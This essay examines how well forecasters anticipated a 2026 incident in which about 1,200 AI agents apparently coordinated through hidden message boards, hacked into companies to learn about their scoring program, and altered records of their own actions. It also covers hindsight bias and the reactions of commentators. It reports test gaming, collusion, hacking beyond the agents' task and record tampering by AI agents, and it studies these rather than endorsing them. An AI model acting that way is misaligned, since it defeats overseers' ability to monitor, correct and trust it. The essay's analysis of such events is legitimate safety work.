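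The warnings that best describe the July incident don't include a date or size, and the texts that do include them describe something else. A reader who combined them in early 2026 could have reasoned that large groups of capable agents were about a year away and that groups of agents might get around safeguards, which would have been a good reason to test agents in groups. A forecast for July would have required one more premise, that isolated agents would find a way to communicate, and none of these texts contains an estimate of how likely that was.

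### Too late, too early, and wrong

The dates these texts gave for capable groups of AI systems were more often too late than too early. Steinhardt named autonomy as a main bottleneck and guessed that a model in 2030 would run for several human working days before it needed a reset or outside feedback. METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. METR's horizon allows a 50% failure rate, so the measures aren't equivalent, but the forecast looks about three years too slow. Steinhardt also cited a median forecast of 2028 for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025.

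SIPRI's essay described agents in 2025 as limited to fairly simple tasks such as managing calendars. It quoted an assessment that agents could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade. The assessment was literally correct, but anyone who planned on having a decade would have been badly unprepared for the following year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a March 2025 article, Todd had described agents as "the next stage of scaling" but gave numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 that proved too low. These forecasts concern the abilities of AI in general, so we can't infer from them how much the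 same people would have underestimated coordination.

Others had expected agents to coordinate poorly. Yan wrote in April 2026 that agents did not pass on discoveries by default, and Kim and colleagues' results suggested that useful teams would have only three or four members. Both had evidence from real systems and may still be right about those systems, but their findings failed as forecasts of what large groups would do that summer.

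Overestimates are harder to find in these texts, but there are some. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post predicted that once a model could reliably work for a day on many kinds of task, it would very quickly progress to weeks, months and years. METR's time horizons have grown fast but steadily, from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 in November. The forecast may not have been tested yet, though, because what counts as "reliably" is debatable.

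The timelines model behind *AI 2027* also overestimated single agents. A central version, running at the scenario's speed, implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's figure in November was a 50% time horizon of one working week. Single agents were therefore behind the scenario, while large groups of them were ahead of it. If coordination had depended mainly on the time horizon, the groups should have been behind too. This is evidence against attributing the July incident to that trend, but it isn't conclusive, because horizons vary a great deal between kinds of task.

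Kokotajlo's clearest failure was his prediction in *What 2026 looks like* that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate territories, each with its own software and permitted opinions. He told Collier that he "basically missed this", although he is unsure how much covert influence goes unnoticed. Collier added that many people in 2021 had expected AI to damage public debate more than it has. Forecasters had therefore already raised an alarm very similar to the one in the *Science* paper, and it had mostly not come true. That doesn't refute the paper's warning, which concerns more capable systems, but it is a reason to consider the warning less likely to come true than the paper's account of the technology alone would suggest.

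### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means reality moved half as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

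They used this to move the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The grades depend on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The forecasters preferred to average by category, which gave them a worse grade. They had predicted that agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. They had also predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual rate was about $20 billion.

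The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model from April 2025, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. They reported both figures. The published graph seems the fairer standard for judging them as forecasters, because readers saw it before the event, but the corrected version is more useful for judging the model.

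The review contains no grade for coordination. The scenario mentions teams of AIs only in late 2026, after the period under review. The review's most relevant comment is that AI was very good at helping people hack, but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". Five months later, hundreds of agents had broken into several companies on their own.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published another update on August 16, about a month after the Hugging Face attack, with only slightly shorter timelines. This is consistent with their definition of the milestone,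 which depends on how useful AI is for writing software and not on whether agents contact each other.

*AI 2027 tracker*, an outside count, lists 53 of the scenario's predictions and classes 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. That percentage makes the record sound much worse than it is, because only four predictions were behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Excluding those 22 gives a success rate of 27 out of 31, or 87%. Both percentages are accurate, so the scenario's supporters and critics could each quote the one that suits them.

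### What a list of successes leaves out

In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander praised Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote, "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions, including the dates of US chip controls and of Cicero, and predicted propaganda that did not appear. People tend to remember the praise more than the exceptions. Readers are also far more likely to come across the story today because so much of it came true. A similar story that went wrong in 2022 would have few readers now.

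Luck alone can produce an impressive record if enough people try. If 100 people each make ten independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, any one person has about a 1.3% chance of getting at least four right. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.013)^100, or over 70%. That person would look like a gifted forecaster afterward. Kokotajlo's record is probably better than luck could explain, because the story gets a long sequence of developments in roughly the right order. But nobody knows how many comparable stories there were, so it isn't possible to calculate how surprising it is that one of them did well.

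The published story also covers only the easier part of the forecast. After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo commented under *What 2026 looks like* to record how he had meant it to continue. In his draft of the next chapter, which he found difficult to write and never finished, AI takes over in 2027. If he had published that chapter in 2021, today's readers would be waiting to see whether a much bolder prediction came true, and they might be less ready to call the whole story accurate.

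The annual State of AI Report publishes its failed predictions as well as its successful ones, which helps readers avoid overestimating how predictable AI is. Each edition ends with about ten testable predictions, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed, even though the forecasters follow the field full-time and look only a year ahead.

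Most failures to forecast coordination were omissions. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament answered questions about mathematics and benchmark scores, and anyone can check their answers. Most people who wrote about AI in those years never mentioned agents finding each other, and an omission is harder to recognize as a mistake than a wrong answer. Counting only the writers who raised the subject makes informed people seem divided about unprompted coordination, when most of them had probably never considered it.

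Kokotajlo anticipated some of this criticism. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his story, and challenged anyone who later held that against him to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better. That's a reasonable demand, because a vague forecast avoids most errors by saying little. A detailed story is very likely to be wrong somewhere, because five steps that each have a 60% chance of happening, given the ones before, have only an 8% chance of all happening. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he knew of no similarly detailed story that he found clearly more plausible.

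## Surprise and recognition after the event

When the details of the Hugging Face attack became public in August 2026, some people who had followed AI for years wrote that they had been badly wrong about it, and others wrote that researchers had seen it coming. These reactions conflict less than they seem to, because the people who admitted surprise were mostly talking about how much coordination there had been, while those who claimed foresight were talking about whether there would be any.

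### Five things Cotra got wrong

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was "very wrong" about when the investigation began. She was about as well placed to expect the attack as anyone outside OpenAI. She had worked on AI safety for eight or nine years, and in March she had publicly raised her forecasts of what agents could do.

There were about 1,200 agents, far more than she had expected. OpenAI's first announcement mentioned several models, so she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that one agent had started some subagents, or that OpenAI had been running a test designed for groups. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators had imagined "three or something".

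Cotra had also discounted press reports that agents were leaving notes for each other. She took them for a garbled reference to the summaries an agent writes for itself when its history gets too long, or thought agents might occasionally have come across each other's files. But the investigators found the main message board, three others on the same service, and at least two places on the open internet where agents communicated.

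The agents already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks, and most of those that joined the attack were looking for information about the scoring program. Cotra had thought they were trying to steal the answers, and the journalist Casey Newton admits to the same mistake in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Cotra was also surprised by how willing agents were to help their peers at a risk to their own tasks, and by their efforts to alter the records of what they had done.

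She held this mistaken picture about a week before August 5, when OpenAI described the attack at Black Hat, a security conference. The attack was already public, so she had clues that no forecaster had in June, but she still guessed far too low. Deliberate messaging between isolated agents seemed so unlikely to her that she found an innocent explanation for a correct news story.

Only three of the five surprises are about coordination. The other two, the agents' aims and their treatment of records, concern cheating, which an agent can do alone. Cotra said in the interview that agents would accept a loss to help the group when it stood to gain a lot, but not when it stood to gain a little.

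Cotra's comparison with earlier cheating suggests why extending a trend would not have been enough to predict the July projects. A year before, an agent that cheated typically spent minutes on it, for example by editing the tests for a program it was supposed to write. METR later described attempts that lasted hours, including one in which an agent accidentally crashed part of METR's testing service and tried to hack in to restart it. The projects in July lasted days. A forecaster could have predicted that duration by extending the earlier trend, but the earlier cases each involved a single agent, so there was no trend in the number of agents to extend to 1,200.

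In a passage that Platformer quotes, Cotra describes the change since then as a jump in propensities, including ambition, deceptiveness and cooperation between agents. The forecasts she had raised in March were about capabilities, so although she was right to raise them, they did not prepare her for what happened in July.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, drew a different lesson, writing that there are no good methods for overseeing groups of agents. Cotra said that before their last visit, the investigators had seen agents post holds and vetoes but could not tell whether these did anything or were "some sort of weird play-acting". If specialists with the messages in front of them were unsure whether the coordination was real, it is hard to believe that its extent was obvious beforehand, although people can predict an event and still have trouble reconstructing it.

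### The informer who never came forward

Patel had argued to Greenblatt, in an interview they recorded during the investigation, that AI systems could not sustain a conspiracy. According to an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he doubted that an AI would start a conspiracy to pass a test, that other instances with different tasks would join it, and that all of them would keep it secret.

The last objection seemed the strongest, because Patel thought a single informer would be enough to stop the coordination. After reading the reports, he withdrew it, saying that he would "officially eat crow". The investigators had used a model to search about 1,200 transcripts for agents that considered alerting people. It found about half a dozen, none of which alerted anyone. One reasoned that there was no user to notify, although by then the agents had internet access and could have sent an email.

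Patel's argument works if agents decide independently. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of informing. The chance that none does is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. Even if each has only a 0.1% chance, at least one informs about 70% of the time.

The result is very different if agents share their inclinations. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has no tendency to inform and a 10% chance that it has a weak one, in which case each copy has a 1% chance of informing. Averaged over both possibilities, an agent's chance is still 0.1%, but the group now stays silent 90% of the time. Patel reached a similar explanation. He said he had underrated how similar the minds of AI systems are when they run on the same model with similar instructions, and how strongly training could make them care about a score that seems trivial to a person.

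The objection also assumes that someone would act on the information. OpenAI staff received a security alert on June 27 about an improvised message board, but the test continued. An agent that wrote to them might have ended the conspiracy, but Patel assumed that it certainly would have.

In the same interview, Patel suggested to Cotra that people in AI safety had stayed fairly calm because such events were "somewhat priced into" their view of the world. They already thought that rewarding AI systems for high scores would lead to this sort of behaviour. Cotra had published her list of surprises four days earlier. Patel's explanation is compatible with her surprise, since someone may expect rewards to produce cheating without expecting hundreds of agents to organise it together. Greenblatt's side of the earlier conversation can't count as a successful forecast, because he was already investigating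 the attack and knew of counterexamples to Patel's objections, which he had agreed to keep confidential.

### "None of this was unanticipated"

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation made the strongest claim that such incidents had been anticipated. On August 26 he discussed three: the attack on Hugging Face, the AISI test in which agents left each other messages on GitHub, and a 2025 espionage campaign in which a hacking group split its operation into harmless-looking pieces and had Claude subagents carry them out. "None of this was unanticipated," he wrote, citing Hammond and colleagues' report and Schroeder de Witt's paper on multi-agent security.

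Those warnings did describe agents colluding and forming swarms that nobody wanted. They fit the espionage campaign at least as well, but in that case people organised the agents. Grouping the three incidents together uses one claim of foresight for both assigned and unprompted coordination. The foundation had also published the report it was judging.

The date of Anderson's post matters even more, because it came out on the same day as the METR and Redwood investigation and did not draw on it. Anderson notes in a footnote that some of the claims were speculative because outside investigations were still going on. The post describes the agents as focused on getting answers to their tests, which was the mistake that Cotra and Newton corrected. So "this" did not include a group of 1,200, the experiments in which agents risked failing, or the attempts to alter records. Anderson and Cotra used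 the same name for the attack but described rather different events.

Anderson did draw a lesson from the incidents, writing that people should give more weight to the risk of large groups of agents suddenly turning on their developers, because copies of a model can go wrong together. This is a sensible reaction to seeing a possibility come true, but it implies that the field had given that possibility too little weight.

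Andrea Baronchelli, one of the 22 researchers who had warned about AI swarms in *Science*, makes a similar but more cautious claim in *AI: the swarm is here*, written after the Black Hat talk and before the full reports. Baronchelli argues that researchers had been saying for years that interaction changes what a group of agents can do. The incident gave that argument a concrete case, but did not prove every claim about swarms. The post lists what nobody knows, including the minimum conditions for agents to think together and what happens as their number grows. For example, ten agents might be redundant, and an eleventh might make a useful division of labour possible. Baronchelli calls for "scaling laws for collectives", which implies that nobody had a curve from which to predict the size of the group.

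In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a 2026 post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the attack "exactly what has been predicted", but on more levels at once than he had considered possible. He adds that readers of LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed such dangers for years, would have dismissed the same events as too neat if someone had posted them as fiction. If he is right, the people most familiar with the general prediction would have rejected an accurate version of it.

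Mowshowitz does point to a specific mechanism, functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though its decision also settled what every sufficiently similar agent will do. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from betraying. Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Copies of the same model may well pass that threshold, so the theory gives a reason to expect them to help each other.

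But when Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all betrayed each other. If those agents were also close copies, a forecaster relying on the theory would have been right about July and wrong about the experiment, and it is easy to remember only the correct prediction.

### Expected, given the training

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical of the more dramatic accounts. He originally described the swarm as an orchestrator with subagents, which was one of Cotra's early guesses, and called it a way of managing long prompts. After reading more of METR's report, he added an update on September 1 saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent programs.

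In the update, Newport also reports that other commentators had pointed out that OpenAI had tuned the model towards cooperation, which might have made the messages "somewhat expected". He had not forecast them himself. Elsewhere in the same post, he calls the messages between unrelated programs the "most unexpected and cool part" of the incident. These statements are compatible if he meant that the messages surprised him at first and made sense once he knew about the training.

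That difference matters for judging foresight. Suppose a forecaster in June thought there was a 60% chance of unprompted messaging if a company trained agents to collaborate, let them all write to one service and gave them impossible tasks, and a 2% chance otherwise. If the forecaster also thought there was a 5% chance that a company would do all three, the overall forecast would be 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 5%. Once OpenAI disclosed that it had done all three, the same person could honestly say that messaging had been more likely than not, but nobody outside the company could have started from the 60% figure.

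Newport's readers disagreed about how much of the cooperation the training explains. One asked why anybody would call it emergent when OpenAI had trained the model for it. Another replied that delegating work to subagents differs from what happened in July, when hundreds of agents with separate tasks organised themselves without a manager. That reader argued that skill at delegating would not obviously carry over to this kind of self-organisation. Newport's update helps explain why the agents wrote to each other at all, but does much less to explain how they formed teams with coordinators and rules.

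Newport also doubts how much the agents' written reasoning can reveal. Models sometimes give plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and they may imitate science fiction when a prompt mentions that they are AI. This weakens conclusions about why agents made sacrifices, since the evidence for their motives comes largely from that reasoning. It doesn't weaken the counts of agents and messages, which investigators took from records of what the agents did.

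### How knowing the outcome changes memory

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias. In one, students read a short account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with a list of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the fighting had ended, while each of four other groups read that a different outcome had occurred. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

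| Outcome | Average estimate by students not told the result | Average estimate by students told this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Only one outcome could be true, so most of the students who were told an outcome were told a false one. Whichever outcome they were told came to seem more likely to them. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the supposed outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still gave that outcome too high a probability. In a third, students overestimated how likely the outcome would seem to people who did not know it.

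Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how well people remembered forecasts they had made about real events. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Later they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. About two-thirds showed this bias after roughly two weeks, and more than four-fifths did after three to six months.

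These experiments are a reason to give less weight to claims of having foreseen the Hugging Face attack, even sincere ones, though they do not show that any particular claim is false. People who wrote warnings in 2025 also have a written record to support their memory. But someone who returns to those warnings after July may make the second mistake Fischhoff found and overestimate how clearly they pointed to the attack for readers at the time.

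Fischhoff and Paul Slovic later found that explaining how things could have turned out differently reduces the bias. Such an explanation is easy to give here. If the agents had never contacted each other, a commentator in August could have argued persuasively that this was to be expected, citing Yan's report that agents do not share discoveries by default, Kim and colleagues' finding that useful teams are small, and the o3 agents that withheld information even when they lost nothing by sharing it.

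### Checking the surprise as well

Hindsight bias makes people underestimate how wrong they were, so Cotra's admission is more credible than a claim of foresight would have been. If her memory of her earlier views shifted, it probably shifted towards the truth, so those views may have been even further off than she remembers. Her account is also more credible because she described specific beliefs, such as her explanation of the notes.

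Expressions of surprise can still mislead, because the attack may seem more surprising to people who want others to take it seriously. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", and he named communication and selflessness among the agents as the scariest part. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which had published its own experiments on groups of agents two weeks earlier, so he was better informed than most. But he had also signed the July letter asking for ways to slow AI development, and the attack strengthened the letter's case. He may also have reacted too strongly to the agents' selflessness, because many of those that volunteered already expected to fail.

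Surprise also depends on what people had thought about. Someone who had never considered whether agents might contact each other could be surprised when they did, even if the available evidence had made it likely. Cotra's surprise is more informative because she had studied related dangers for years and had considered some explanations for this attack.

| Observer | When | Described as expected | Described as surprising |
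|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation | August 26, without the investigators' findings | Collusion and rogue swarms | Nothing named |
| Cotra | August 28 | Nothing named | Scale, messaging, aims, help for peers, altered records |
| Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase | August 29 | The general pattern | How many predictions came true at once |
| Clark | August 31 | Nothing named | Communication and selflessness |
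| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | September 1 | Partly, by safety researchers | Silence of possible informers |
| Newport | Original post, then update of September 1 | Messaging, perhaps, given the training | Messages between unrelated programs |

One person could consistently have made most of these statements. A group of more than a thousand is one form of contact between isolated agents, so it cannot have been more likely than contact of any kind. A forecaster might reasonably have given 30% to some contact by the end of 2026 and 1% to a group of that size. The Brier scores would have been 0.49 and 0.98. The same forecaster could honestly have said in one interview that such contact was no great shock and in another that the attack was astonishing.

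Some of the disagreement is real, though. Only if practice at collaborating made OpenAI's agents seek each other out are Newport's commentators right that the company should have expected the messages. Anderson would find it more worrying if the agents had learned to do this from training in general. Anthropic's agents also left each other messages, and Anderson suggests finding out whether they too had been trained with subagents.
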